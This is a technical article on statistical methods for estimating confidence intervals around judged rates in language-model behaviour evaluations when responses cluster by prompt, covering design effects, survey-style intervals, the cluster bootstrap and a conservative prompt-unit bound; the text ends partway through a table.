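# Confidence intervals and permutation tests for judged binary rates when responses cluster by prompt

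## What a judged rate estimates, and why responses to one prompt count as a cluster

Researchers who test a language model for some behaviour, such as flattering the user or giving dangerous advice, usually write a set of prompts, draw several responses to each and have a judge mark every response yes or no. The judge is a person or, increasingly, another language model. The judged rate is the share of responses marked yes. A model's output is partly random, so its responses to the same prompt vary, and any rate from a finite number of responses is uncertain. A confidence interval puts a range around one rate. A permutation test compares two rates by reshuffling the data many times and counting how often the reshuffled difference is at least as large as the observed one. Both give misleading results when an analyst counts a hundred responses to ten prompts as a hundred independent observations.

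The definition of a judged rate includes the rule for what counts as a yes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studies models that turn broadly harmful after training on narrow bad advice. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and again for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned only if alignment is below 30 and coherence is at least 50. Changing either threshold can change the rate even if the model stays the same. More generally, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) argues that an observed harm rate depends jointly on the model, the way the tester elicits answers, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol. Judges also make mistakes that shift the rate, and collecting more samples does not correct that shift.

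### The data and two ways to average them

With n prompts and m responses to each, there are nm marks in all. The table shows invented data for two arms, which are the conditions being compared (say, a model before and after a fine-tune). Each arm has ten responses to each of the same ten prompts. The table gives the number of hits, which are responses the judge marks yes.

| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
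|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 20 of 100 |
| Arm B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 32 of 100 |

Arm A's judged rate is 0.20 and arm B's is 0.32. The hits are spread unevenly across prompts. In arm A, two prompts account for 14 of the 20 hits, and five prompts have none.

The response-weighted rate divides all hits by all responses. The prompt-weighted rate averages the prompts' own rates, which for arm A are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8. The two rates are equal when every prompt has the same number of responses. Suppose someone samples arm A's tenth prompt 100 times instead of 10 and gets 80 hits. The response-weighted rate rises to 92 of 190, or 0.48, although the model's behavior hasn't changed, and the prompt-weighted rate stays at 0.20. Nadaf, for example, drew 50 responses per question on eight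 core prompts and 4 per question on a wider battery, so a response-weighted rate would give each core prompt more than twelve times the weight of each prompt in the wider battery. The prompt-weighted rate is usually the better default, because the number of responses per prompt tends to reflect the evaluator's budget and is a poor guide to how often users ask such things.

### Confidence intervals, coverage and p-values

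The textbook interval for a rate from N independent observations is the rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate)/N). For arm A, with a rate of 0.20 and N = 100, the square root is 0.04 and the interval is 0.20 ± 0.08. This is the naive interval, because the formula assumes the 100 responses are independent.

The "95%" in a 95% confidence interval describes the method used to compute it. If the whole study were repeated many times and an interval computed each time, the method's coverage would be the share of intervals that contained the true value. A method with a nominal 95% coverage can have a much lower actual coverage if its assumptions fail. The 95% is not the probability that arm A's true rate lies within this particular interval, though people often read it that way. According to *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a high proportion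 of respondents overstate the certainty that an interval contains the true value.

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed 12 points if arms A and B had the same true rate. A small p-value means that the data would be surprising if the rates were equal, not that the rates are unlikely to be equal. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) is a guide to the ways people misread p-values and confidence intervals.

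Both definitions rely on repeating the study, but they don't specify whether a repeat means collecting new responses to the same ten prompts or writing ten new prompts of the same kind. A method for computing confidence intervals can have 95% coverage under one kind of repeat and far less under the other.

### A fixed battery or a population of prompts

Repeating the evaluation with the same ten prompts suits a claim about how often the model shows the behaviour on those prompts. Repeating it with new prompts suits a claim about the population the ten stand for, such as requests for medical advice in general. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same distinction for right and wrong answers. It calls performance on the fixed set "benchmark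 accuracy" and performance on all potential items similar to those in the set "generalized accuracy".

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) has an example that shows the difference between the two claims. One model answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and a rival answers 52, and both always give the same answer to the same question. The rival is certainly better on those 100 questions. But a different 100 from the same pool would typically shift either model's score by about 5, so a lead of 2 is weak evidence that the rival is better on the whole pool. NIST notes in its announcement of the report that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, whose intervals are wider because they account for the selection of the questions.

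The arithmetic behind this is short. Let pᵢ be the rate that prompt i would show after endlessly many responses. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of an average score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the sampling of answers. For yes-or-no marks, with m responses to each prompt, the split reads:

variance of the judged rate = Var(pᵢ)/n + E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]/(nm)

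Here Var(pᵢ) is the variance of the rates across the population of prompts, and E is the average over that population. The term Var(pᵢ)/n arises because some batches of ten prompts happen to contain more provocative ones than others. The term containing m comes from the randomness of the responses. Drawing more responses per prompt drives the response term towards zero but doesn't change the prompt term, whereas adding prompts shrinks both. *Beyond the Singular* (2025), which also models each prompt's difficulty as a draw from an unknown distribution, finds the same dependence on n but concentrates on the number of responses because the size of a benchmark is typically fixed.

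Miller works through a case in which the pᵢ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that Var(pᵢ) is 1/12 and the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 1/6. Going from one response per prompt to two cuts the variance by a third, and going to four cuts it by half. No number of responses can cut it by more than two thirds. For ten prompts, the formula gives these standard deviations of the judged rate:

| Responses per prompt | Repeats with the same ten prompts | Repeats with ten new prompts | Naive formula |
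|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.129 | 0.158 | 0.158 |
| 10 | 0.041 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| 100 | 0.013 | 0.092 | 0.016 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.091 | 0.005 |

For a fixed battery, any error in the naive formula makes the interval too wide, which loses some precision but does no other harm. For a population of prompts, the formula gives the correct width with one response per prompt, half the correct width with ten, and about 1/18 of it with a thousand.

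Wang thinks evaluators seldom want to make a claim about only a fixed battery of prompts. Such a claim suits a driving-theory test whose questions are public, or a list of famous open problems, but in most evaluations people care about the ability behind the questions. The same is usually true of evaluations of behaviour. But a developer who wants to know whether a patch corrected ten known failures has a question about a fixed battery, and can answer it by sampling many responses to each of those ten prompts.

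One fair objection to the population claim is that the population is usually a fiction. Researchers rarely draw prompts at random from a list of all prompts; someone writes ten that seem apt. Miller describes the population as hypothetical, infinite and unseen. An interval can account for chance in which prompts were drawn, but not for bias in how their author chose them. Nadaf cites an earlier study by Betley and colleagues that found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on 8 selected questions and in 6% on a pre-registered battery of 48. Because the eight were selected, the gap may not be due to chance, and an interval that treats them as random draws is not guaranteed to include 6%. This is a good reason to describe the population narrowly, but it doesn't justify returning to the naive interval, which, when read as a statement about the population, amounts to assuming a hundred random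 prompts instead of ten.

Some evaluators decide separately for each factor whether to treat it as random or fixed. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats test items and prompt wordings as random, so that the claim extends to others that could have been used. It treats temperature and model as fixed because researchers usually choose their judge models on purpose. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026), which has only twelve families of test cases, is more cautious. It reports the uncertainty from the choice of families separately from the uncertainty of repeated sampling, and it disclaims any inference to a population. Either approach is defensible if the evaluator chooses it early. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation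 of Large Language Models* (2026) asks evaluators to define precisely and in advance what they measure, partly because the definition limits the claims that the results can support, though the document does not cover how to interpret results.

### Why responses to one prompt resemble each other

For a given prompt, the responses are independent, because each is a separate call to the model with fresh randomness. Once the prompt is itself drawn from a population, the m responses are no longer independent, because they share the prompt's topic, its difficulty, and how strongly its wording elicits the behaviour. For example, a model may refuse a blunt request for something harmful every time, but answer most of the time when the same request is placed inside a short story.

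In arm A, we can measure how much responses to the same prompt resemble each other by counting pairs. If we pick one of the 20 hits at random and then another response to the same prompt, the second response is also a hit 52% of the time (94 of 180 possible pairs), compared with 20% for a response picked from the whole set.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the standard measure of this. It is the correlation between two responses to the same prompt. *Can the buck always be passed to the highest level of clustering?* gives an equivalent form, provided that observations are independent within a given cluster: the variance of the cluster means divided by the total variance. With yes-or-no marks the equivalence takes two lines. Two responses to prompt i are both hits with probability pᵢ², so averaging over prompts and subtracting p², where p is the rate in the population, leaves a covariance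 of Var(pᵢ). A single mark has variance p(1 − p). Hence

ρ = Var(pᵢ) / (p(1 − p)),

which in Miller's evenly spread case is (1/12)/(1/4), or one third.

At ρ = 0 every prompt has the same rate, so it doesn't matter which prompt a response came from. At ρ = 1 all responses to a prompt get the same mark. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* illustrates this extreme with seminar groups in which all students in a group have the same examination grade, though the grade may differ between groups. A language model can reach ρ = 1 at temperature zero, the setting at which it always takes the most likely next word. In Miller's example, a test with one-word true-or-false answers, switching to temperature zero triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. All of the variance then lies between questions, and repeated answers to the same question are identical.

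ρ is hard to estimate from real marks. For yes-or-no outcomes, *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* warns that ρ depends on how common the outcome is, and therefore recommends estimating it separately for each arm. It adds that the estimate is often very imprecise when there are few clusters, and ten prompts are surely few.

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark paper on cultural values, cites work by the economist Alberto Abadie and colleagues for the point that the need to cluster depends on how researchers sampled the units and assigned the treatments, and that correlation within clusters (a high ρ) is not enough to establish it. Arm A's hits are equally correlated within prompts whichever claim the evaluator makes, but the evaluator has to treat each prompt as a cluster only when the claim is about a population of prompts.

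A cluster can also be larger than one prompt. MGSM, a mathematics test that Miller discusses, asks the same questions in many languages, and a model that gets a problem wrong in English will often get it wrong in French. Translations of one question therefore belong in one cluster, as do close paraphrases of one request. Nadaf uses the unique prompt cluster as the unit of inference because responses to one prompt are correlated, and counting them separately would inflate every sample size.

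### Why the error is hard to see

Ecologists use the term pseudoreplication for counting repeated measurements of one unit as independent replicates. The mistake persists in careful work because it changes the width of the interval but not the estimate. Arm A's estimated rate is 0.20 under any method of analysis.

The naive interval depends only on the number of hits and the number of responses. Suppose ten prompts get ten responses each, and 20 of the 100 responses are hits. The interval is 0.20 ± 0.08 whether every prompt produces two hits or two prompts always trigger the behaviour and the other eight never do. But replacing one prompt could move the rate by ten percentage points in the second case, and would probably change it little in the first. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) found the same problem on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates mathematics problems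 from templates. As the test problems came from fewer templates, the true spread of the score tripled, but the naive interval stayed nearly the same width.

Drawing more responses from the same prompts makes the naive interval more misleading. If the evaluator drew 100 responses per prompt from arm A and every prompt kept its rate, the interval would shrink to less than a third of its width, and the study would look more thorough even though it included no new prompts. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Google's Gemini models, acknowledges that its tests treated 8,830 responses to 350 prompts as independent and that a clustered analysis would give intervals roughly 2.3 times as wide. Every main effect kept its direction when reanalyzed by prompt, so a reader who looked only at the rates would not have noticed the problem. The loss of information depends on ρ and m through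 a ratio called the design effect, and even a moderate ρ causes a large loss when m is large. With a ρ of 0.258 and 20 responses per prompt, *Who Gets Named* (2026) estimates that its 2,400 responses are equivalent to about 407 independent ones.

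## Intervals built from the variance between prompts

Survey statisticians have dealt with clustered yes-or-no data for decades. Most of their methods start from an interval for independent observations and give it either a larger variance or a smaller sample size, so this section describes those intervals first.

### Intervals for independent responses

Suppose x of N independent responses are hits, so that the observed rate is p̂ = x/N, and let z = 1.96. The naive interval of the previous section, usually known as the normal or Wald interval, is

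p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/N)

The square root is the standard error, an estimate of how much p̂ would vary between repeats. The true variance of p̂ is p(1 − p)/N, where p is the unknown true rate, and the Wald formula substitutes p̂ for p. With no hits, p̂ and the standard error are both 0, so the interval is [0, 0]. This is too narrow, because a model with a true rate of 3% produces no hits in 100 responses about one time in twenty. With one to three hits in 100 responses, the lower limit is negative. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows both problems in real results from a 20-question tool-use benchmark, where some Wald intervals have zero width and others extend below 0 or above 1.

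The Wilson interval (1927) avoids the substitution. It contains every candidate rate p for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error computed from the candidate itself. The condition is (p̂ − p)² ≤ z²p(1 − p)/N, which is quadratic in p and has the solution

[p̂ + z²/(2N) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/N + z²/(4N²))] / (1 + z²/N)

With no hits, the limits are 0 and z²/(N + z²).

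The Clopper-Pearson interval (1934) uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower limit is the rate at which x or more hits would have a probability of 0.025, and its upper limit is the rate at which x or fewer hits would have that probability. Statistics packages compute both from the Beta distribution:

lower limit = 2.5% quantile of Beta(x, N − x + 1)
upper limit = 97.5% quantile of Beta(x + 1, N − x)

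With no hits the lower limit is 0, and the upper limit solves (1 − p)^N = 0.025.

| Interval | 20 hits in 100 | 0 hits in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | [0.122, 0.278] | [0, 0] |
| Wilson | [0.133, 0.289] | [0, 0.037] |
| Clopper-Pearson | [0.127, 0.292] | [0, 0.036] |

For independent responses, the coverage of the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval never falls below 95%. The interval is usually wider than necessary, so Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval instead. With 20 hits in 100 responses, the choice hardly matters. None of the three intervals accounts for clustering.

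### The design effect and the effective sample size

Take one prompt's m marks, each of them 1 or 0. Every mark has variance p(1 − p). By the definition of ρ, every pair of different marks has covariance ρp(1 − p), and there are m(m − 1) such pairs if each order counts separately. The variance of the prompt's number of hits is the sum of all these terms:

mp(1 − p) + m(m − 1)ρp(1 − p) = mp(1 − p)[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

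The n prompts are independent draws from the population, so their variances add up. Dividing the sum by (nm)² gives

variance of the judged rate = p(1 − p)[1 + (m − 1)ρ]/(nm)

This is the same two-part split as in the previous section, because Var(pᵢ) is ρp(1 − p) and the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is (1 − ρ)p(1 − p).

Without the square bracket, the formula is the variance for nm independent responses. The bracket, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is therefore the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. Leslie Kish named this factor the design effect in his 1965 textbook *Survey Sampling*. Dividing the number of responses by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent responses that would be equally precise:

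effective sample size = nm/[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

As m grows, the effective sample size approaches n/ρ and never exceeds it. For ten prompts:

| ρ | 10 responses per prompt | 100 per prompt | 1,000 per prompt | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92 | 503 | 910 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 53 | 92 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.4 | 22 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

At ρ = 0.4, ten responses per prompt already give most of the precision that ten prompts can provide, so any further budget should go to new prompts. At ρ = 0.01, even the hundredth response to a prompt adds useful precision. Few evaluators know ρ in advance, so the table is mostly useful for seeing how much the benefit of additional responses depends on it.

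Arm A's data give a rough estimate of ρ. In the previous section, a second response to the same prompt was a hit 52.2% of the time when the first one was, compared with 20% overall. This makes ρ about (0.522 × 0.20 − 0.20²)/(0.20 × 0.80), or 0.40, and the design effect about 4.6.

### The standard error from prompt means

An evaluator can skip the estimation of ρ altogether by treating each prompt's rate as one observation. The rates of separately drawn prompts are independent, so the ordinary formula for the standard error of an average applies to them. If p̂ᵢ is the observed rate of prompt i,

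standard error = √(Σ(p̂ᵢ − p̂)²/(n(n − 1)))

Miller recommends this method for questions that a model answers several times. He warns that a standard error computed from the pooled answers is inconsistent, so it doesn't converge to the right value as the sample grows.

After averaging within prompts, the spread of the p̂ᵢ still includes the randomness of the responses, because each p̂ᵢ depends on both its prompt and chance in its ten responses. In arm A the variance of the ten rates is 0.082. About 0.010 of that is response noise, and the remaining 0.073 is real difference between prompts.

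For arm A the squared deviations sum to 0.74, so the standard error is √(0.74/90) = 0.091, compared with the naive 0.040. Squaring the ratio of the two gives a design effect of about 5.1. The effective sample size is therefore 100/5.1, or about 19, which means the 100 responses estimate the rate about as precisely as 19 independent responses would.

Miller's own clustered standard error looks different. Let s be a single mark, s̄ the overall average and N the total number of marks. Then

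(standard error)² = (1/N²) Σ over clusters Σᵢ Σⱼ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

where i and j both run over the marks in one cluster. The products with i = j add up to the naive variance. The products with i ≠ j are positive when two responses to one prompt tend to fall on the same side of the average, so they add whatever the clustering adds.

The double sum within a cluster is the square of a single sum, (Σᵢ(sᵢ − s̄))². When every prompt has m responses, the single sum equals m(p̂ᵢ − p̂), the m² cancels against the N² = n²m² in front, and the formula becomes Σ(p̂ᵢ − p̂)²/n². This is the squared standard error of the prompt means with n² in place of n(n − 1). For arm A it gives a standard error of 0.086 instead of 0.091, and a design effect of 4.6, exactly the figure from counting pairs. The two standard errors differ by about 5% with ten prompts and are practically the same with a hundred.

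The correction can be large on ordinary benchmarks too. For MGSM, whose 2,500 questions are 250 problems, each in ten languages, Miller computed a clustered standard error 1.88 times the naive one. This implies a design effect of about 3.5, a ρ of about 0.28 and an effective sample size of roughly 700.

When prompts have unequal numbers of responses, the standard error of the prompt means applies to the prompt-weighted rate, while Miller's formula applies to the response-weighted rate. If a cluster includes paraphrases or translations, its rate is the average over all of them, and n is the number of clusters.

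### From a standard error to an interval

The estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is an adequate interval when there are many prompts. With only ten, the standard error is itself estimated imprecisely, so the multiplier is usually taken from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For nine degrees of freedom the multiplier is 2.26, and arm A's interval is 0.20 ± 0.205, or [−0.005, 0.405].

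A rate cannot be negative, so the lower limit becomes 0. The negative value arises because the interval is symmetric around 0.20, while possible rates extend only 0.20 below it and 0.80 above.

*A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* extends Wilson's interval to clustered data by replacing N with the effective sample size in the same quadratic equation. For arm A, with p̂ = 0.20 and an effective size of 19.5, the limits are 0.08 and 0.42. The interval stays between 0 and 1 and reaches further above the estimate than below it.

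Korn and Graubard had made the same substitution in the Clopper-Pearson interval in 1998, in *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts*. Surveys often find only a handful of people with a rare condition, and analysts were using normal intervals even then, because binomial intervals don't apply to clustered data. Ward (2019), in *kg nchs*, a description of software for the US National Center for Health Statistics, gives the recipe in full. Applied to arm A, it runs as follows:

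1. Divide p̂(1 − p̂) by the squared clustered standard error. This is the effective sample size, 0.16/0.0082 = 19.5.
2. Shrink it to allow for the few degrees of freedom, by multiplying by the squared ratio of two t multipliers, one for the number of responses minus one and one for the number of clusters minus one. Here that is (1.98/2.26)² = 0.77, which leaves 15.0.
3. Multiply by the rate to get the effective number of hits, 15.0 × 0.20 = 3.0.
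4. Compute the Clopper-Pearson interval for that many hits in that many observations. The numbers don't have to be whole, since the formula in terms of the Beta distribution accepts fractions.

In a survey with strata, the degrees of freedom are the number of clusters minus the number of strata. Arm A's 20 hits in 100 become 3 hits in 15, which gives an interval of [0.04, 0.48].

| Method, for a population of prompts | Arm A, 95% interval |
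|---|---|
| Naive Wald, 100 responses | [0.12, 0.28] |
| t interval from prompt means | [−0.005, 0.405] |
| Wilson at effective size 19.5 | [0.08, 0.42] |
| Wilson at effective size 15.0 | [0.07, 0.45] |
| Korn-Graubard | [0.04, 0.48] |

All the clustered intervals are at least twice as wide as the naive one, and they differ much less from each other than from it. Some of the difference among them arises because the plain Wilson calculation omits step 2. An evaluator with ten prompts should include that step, because otherwise the interval treats the estimated design effect as known. The rest arises because Clopper-Pearson is conservative. The CDC, the US public health agency, describes the Korn-Graubard approach as generally conservative and as performing well for proportions near 0 or 1.

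The National Center for Health Statistics would not publish arm A's rate. According to Ward, the center suppresses any proportion with an effective sample size below 30 or an interval at least 0.30 wide, and arm A meets both conditions. Evaluators of language models have good reasons to use small batteries and needn't adopt that rule, but it shows how small a sample of ten prompts is by another field's standards.

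Evaluators who use survey software should check which interval it prints. The routine described in SAS's *The SURVEYFREQ Procedure* computes Wald-type limits from the clustered variance by default and offers Wilson limits as one of the alternatives.

### The cluster bootstrap

A bootstrap estimates how much a result varies by drawing new samples from the data at hand. The ordinary version draws single responses and has the same flaw as the naive interval. The cluster bootstrap draws whole prompts:

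1. Put the n prompts in a list, each with all its marks.
2. Draw n prompts from the list at random with replacement. Some prompts will come up twice or more and others not at all, and each brings all its marks every time.
3. Compute the judged rate of this artificial sample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. Bowyer and colleagues use 10,000 repeats for their bootstrap intervals.
5. Sort the resulting rates and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the limits.

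The interval for arm A is about [0.05, 0.38]. Much of its width comes from the prompt with eight hits, which is absent from about a third of the artificial samples and appears twice or more in about a quarter. Resampling the responses within each prompt as well is unnecessary because the observed rates already include the response noise.

The standard deviation of the resampled rates is 0.086 (apart from simulation error), the same as Miller's clustered standard error. For a plain rate, the bootstrap therefore mostly repeats a one-line calculation, and Miller considers it unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated. A ratio of two arms' rates would be a complicated estimator. The percentile interval is also narrower than the t interval because it doesn't adjust for having only ten prompts.

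### When no response is a hit

Suppose a model gives no harmful answer in ten responses to each of ten prompts. Every prompt's rate is 0, so the standard error of the prompt means is also 0. The cluster bootstrap returns [0, 0] too, because resampling prompts that have no harmful answers can't produce one. More repeats don't help. Bowyer and colleagues found zero-width bootstrap and Wald intervals on the 15 problems of a mathematics competition.

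The Korn-Graubard interval does not collapse, but its failure is harder to spot. When p̂ = 0, the formula for the effective sample size gives 0/0, so by convention the software uses the actual number of responses. The correction for clustering therefore disappears when the data can't show how strong the clustering is. Ward gives an example of 376 visits to doctors by Hispanic men aged 18 to 44, none of whom had congestive heart failure. The interval is [0, 0.0098], the same as for 376 independent visits. Under the official standards, a statistician reviews such a result. For the hundred harmless answers, the same convention gives an upper limit of 0.036, which readers should not apply to new prompts.

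The standard error can also be 0 when there are hits. If every prompt produced exactly two hits in ten responses, the prompt means would all be 0.20 and their standard error would be 0, although chance alone should have made them vary. The estimated design effect would be 0, but the true one can't be below 1 if the prompts are independent draws with equal numbers of responses. A sensible safeguard is to cap the effective sample size at the number of responses.

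Any solution to the no-hit case needs information about ρ from elsewhere. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* estimates ρ on separate pilot data and multiplies the naive standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). If the naive standard error is 0, the result is still 0, but the pilot estimate of ρ also gives an effective sample size. With ρ = 0.4, the hundred harmless answers have an effective sample size of about 22, and the Clopper-Pearson upper limit is 0.16. However, a value of ρ from an arm with a 20% rate may not suit one with a rate near zero. Assuming the worst case, ρ = 1, leads to the prompt-unit bound of the next section.

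Another option is a Bayesian model, which requires specifying in advance how plausible each value of ρ is. Bowyer and colleagues say they know of no readily available frequentist method tailored to such clustered data, which seems to overlook the survey intervals above. They propose a model in which each cluster's rate comes from a Beta distribution around the overall rate. A parameter d controls how close the cluster rates are to the overall rate, and ρ equals 1/(1 + d). The overall rate has a uniform prior from 0 to 1, and d has a prior with mean 1. With no hits in arm A's design, the upper limit of the 95% interval from such a model must fall between 0.036, the value for 100 independent responses, and 0.28, the value for ten. Where it falls in that range depends heavily on the prior for d, though readers can at least see that assumption.

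### What few prompts do to the standard error

Ward's main example is a survey of 45,710 visits to US doctors. For the share of patients with congestive heart failure, the effective sample size is 8,959, so the design effect is about 5.1, the same as arm A's. But the survey has 2,129 degrees of freedom, while arm A has nine. An interval can account for a large design effect, but with only ten prompts the standard error may be badly wrong, and it tends to be too small.

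One reason is that deviations from the sample's own average are smaller, taken together, than deviations from the true rate, because the sample's average sits in the middle of the sample. With equal cluster sizes, the variance formula with n² in the denominator gives a result that is on average too small by a factor of (n − 1)/n. It is 10% too low with ten prompts and a third too low with three.

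The more serious reason is that the sample may contain no provocative prompts. In a population with arm A's mixture of rates, a fifth of prompts have a rate of 0.6 or 0.8, so about one in nine batches of ten prompts (0.8¹⁰ = 0.11) contains none of them. A typical batch without them might have seven prompts with a rate of 0 and three with rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The judged rate is then 0.06, the standard error is 0.034, and the t interval runs from 0 to 0.14, entirely below the true rate of 0.20. The missing prompts lowered both the estimate and the standard error. For rare behaviours, these intervals therefore fail mostly by being too low, which is the more dangerous direction in a safety evaluation.

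The standard repairs deal with different parts of this.

The t multiplier allows for noise in the standard error. It rises from 2.26 with ten prompts to 2.78 with five and 4.30 with three. It would be exactly right if the prompts' rates followed a normal distribution. Bowyer and colleagues point out that the t distribution requires the estimated variance to be independent of the average, but that the two are dependent for yes-or-no data. The batch above shows the effect of this dependence.

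CR2, a correction by Bell and McCaffrey, removes the arithmetical shortfall. It enlarges each cluster's deviation according to how much the cluster pulls the average towards itself. For a plain rate, it divides a cluster's squared deviation by 1 minus the cluster's share of all responses. With ten equal clusters, each share is a tenth, and CR2 raises the standard error from 0.086 to 0.091. When clusters are equal in size, the ordinary standard error of the prompt means already includes this correction.

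CR2 matters when the clusters are unequal. In the previous section's example, arm A's tenth prompt had 100 responses and the others had ten each, which raised the response-weighted rate to 0.48. That prompt has more than half of all responses, so it pulls the average close to its own rate and its deviation looks small. Miller's formula gives a standard error of 0.18, and CR2 gives 0.25. Software usually calculates separate degrees of freedom for CR2, and these fall well below n − 1 when one cluster dominates.

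The wild cluster bootstrap replaces the t table with a reference distribution made from the data. To test whether the true rate could be, say, 0.35, the analyst subtracts 0.35 from each prompt's rate, flips the signs of a random selection of these differences, and computes the t statistic. The analyst repeats this many times and counts how often the sign-flipped statistic is at least as extreme as the real one. The 95% interval contains every candidate rate for which this happens more than 5% of the time. Arm A has only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of signs, so a computer can run them all, and the interval is [0, 0.40], almost the same as the t interval.

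This method works when the differences aren't normally distributed, but sign reversal works best when they are roughly symmetric, and arm A's are not. It also needs enough clusters. Five prompts allow only 32 sign patterns, so the lowest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. Because this is above 0.05, a 95% interval can't exclude any rate.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* describes CR2 and the wild cluster bootstrap as improvements that still rely on the clusters in the analysed sample. For example, the batch with no provocative prompts has no data on a fifth of the population, and no adjustment to its standard error can supply that data.

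### Intervals for a fixed battery

For a claim about a fixed battery, only the randomness of the responses counts. Prompt i's observed rate has a sampling variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/m, and averaging over the battery gives the estimate

(standard error)² = (1/n²) Σ p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ)/(m − 1)

The m − 1 corrects for using observed rates, as n − 1 does above. In arm A the terms p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ) sum to 0.86, the standard error is √(0.86/900) = 0.031, and the interval is 0.20 ± 0.06, narrower than the naive ± 0.08. On average the variance is 1 − ρ times the naive one, so strong clustering now makes the estimate more precise. A prompt that always or never triggers the behaviour adds no noise when the evaluator repeats the same battery.

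The formula has the same weakness at zero as the Wald interval. Five of arm A's prompts contribute nothing to the sum, though any of them could have a true rate of a few per cent, and a battery with no hits again gets [0, 0]. In that case the binomial interval can validly be used instead. With true rates p₁ to pₙ, the probability of seeing no hits is the product of all the (1 − pᵢ)^m. For a given average rate p, this product is at most the binomial value, (1 − p)^(nm), which it reaches when all the prompts have the same rate. The Clopper-Pearson upper limit of 0.036 for no hits in 100 responses therefore holds for the average rate on these ten prompts, however much they differ.

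Some claims fall between these two, as when an evaluator draws ten prompts at random from a written list of 20 and wants the rate for the whole list. Survey textbooks use a finite-population correction for this case, and *How Many Sources* includes it in its predictions. The correction multiplies the variance between prompts by 1 minus the fraction of the list used. If arm A's prompts came from a list of 20, the standard error would be √(0.5 × 0.0073 + 0.00096), or 0.068. With a list of 100 it would be 0.087, close to the 0.091 for an unlimited population. With a list of ten it would be 0.031, the fixed-battery value.

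## The prompt-unit bound and other conservative intervals

For a population of prompts, the intervals in the previous section mostly estimate from the sample how much prompts differ. With ten prompts that estimate can be far too low, and with no hits there is nothing to estimate it from. An evaluator can instead assume that prompts differ as much as possible. The resulting intervals are wider, but some have guaranteed coverage however few prompts there are.

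### The bound and its proof

The prompt-unit bound is the Wilson interval with the number of prompts, n, in place of the number of responses. Arm A has a rate of 0.20 on ten prompts, so its interval is the same as for 2 hits in 10 independent responses, [0.06, 0.51]. The Clopper-Pearson formula gives [0.03, 0.56]. Bowyer and colleagues provide SciPy code for both, but SciPy's function accepts only whole numbers of hits. A rate of 0.06 on 52 prompts amounts to 3.12 hits, so an analyst would have to use the formulas directly.

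The proof takes three lines. Let p̂ᵢ be the observed rate of prompt i, and let μ be the true rate in the population of prompts, so that p̂ᵢ has mean μ. Squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger, so p̂ᵢ² ≤ p̂ᵢ, and therefore E[p̂ᵢ²] ≤ μ. It follows that

Var(p̂ᵢ) = E[p̂ᵢ²] − μ² ≤ μ − μ² = μ(1 − μ)

The prompt-weighted rate is the average of n independent p̂ᵢ, so its variance is at most μ(1 − μ)/n, the variance of the share of hits in n independent responses. The variance reaches this bound only when every p̂ᵢ is 0 or 1, which is the case ρ = 1.

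The proof does not depend on how many responses each prompt has or how those responses relate to each other. The bound still holds if a model at temperature zero returns the same answer ten times, or if all ten responses come from one long conversation.

The Wilson interval excludes μ only when the judged rate differs from μ by more than 1.96 × √(μ(1 − μ)/n). The true standard deviation of the judged rate is no larger than that square root, so the interval excludes μ only when the judged rate is more than 1.96 true standard deviations from μ. If the judged rate is roughly normally distributed, this happens at most 5% of the time.

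The bound's main advantage is that it needs only the overall rate and the number of prompts, so a reader can compute it from a published table without the raw marks. Nadaf uses it for a set of rates whose individual marks were no longer available. The bound also helps with unlucky batches. The previous section's batch without provocative prompts had a judged rate of 0.06, and its t interval missed the true rate of 0.20. The prompt-unit bound for that batch is [0.01, 0.36], which contains the true rate because low spread in the sample can't narrow the bound.

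The price depends on ρ. Dividing the assumed standard error by the true one gives 1/√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m), which is roughly how many times wider than necessary the interval is:

| ρ | 10 responses per prompt | 100 responses per prompt |
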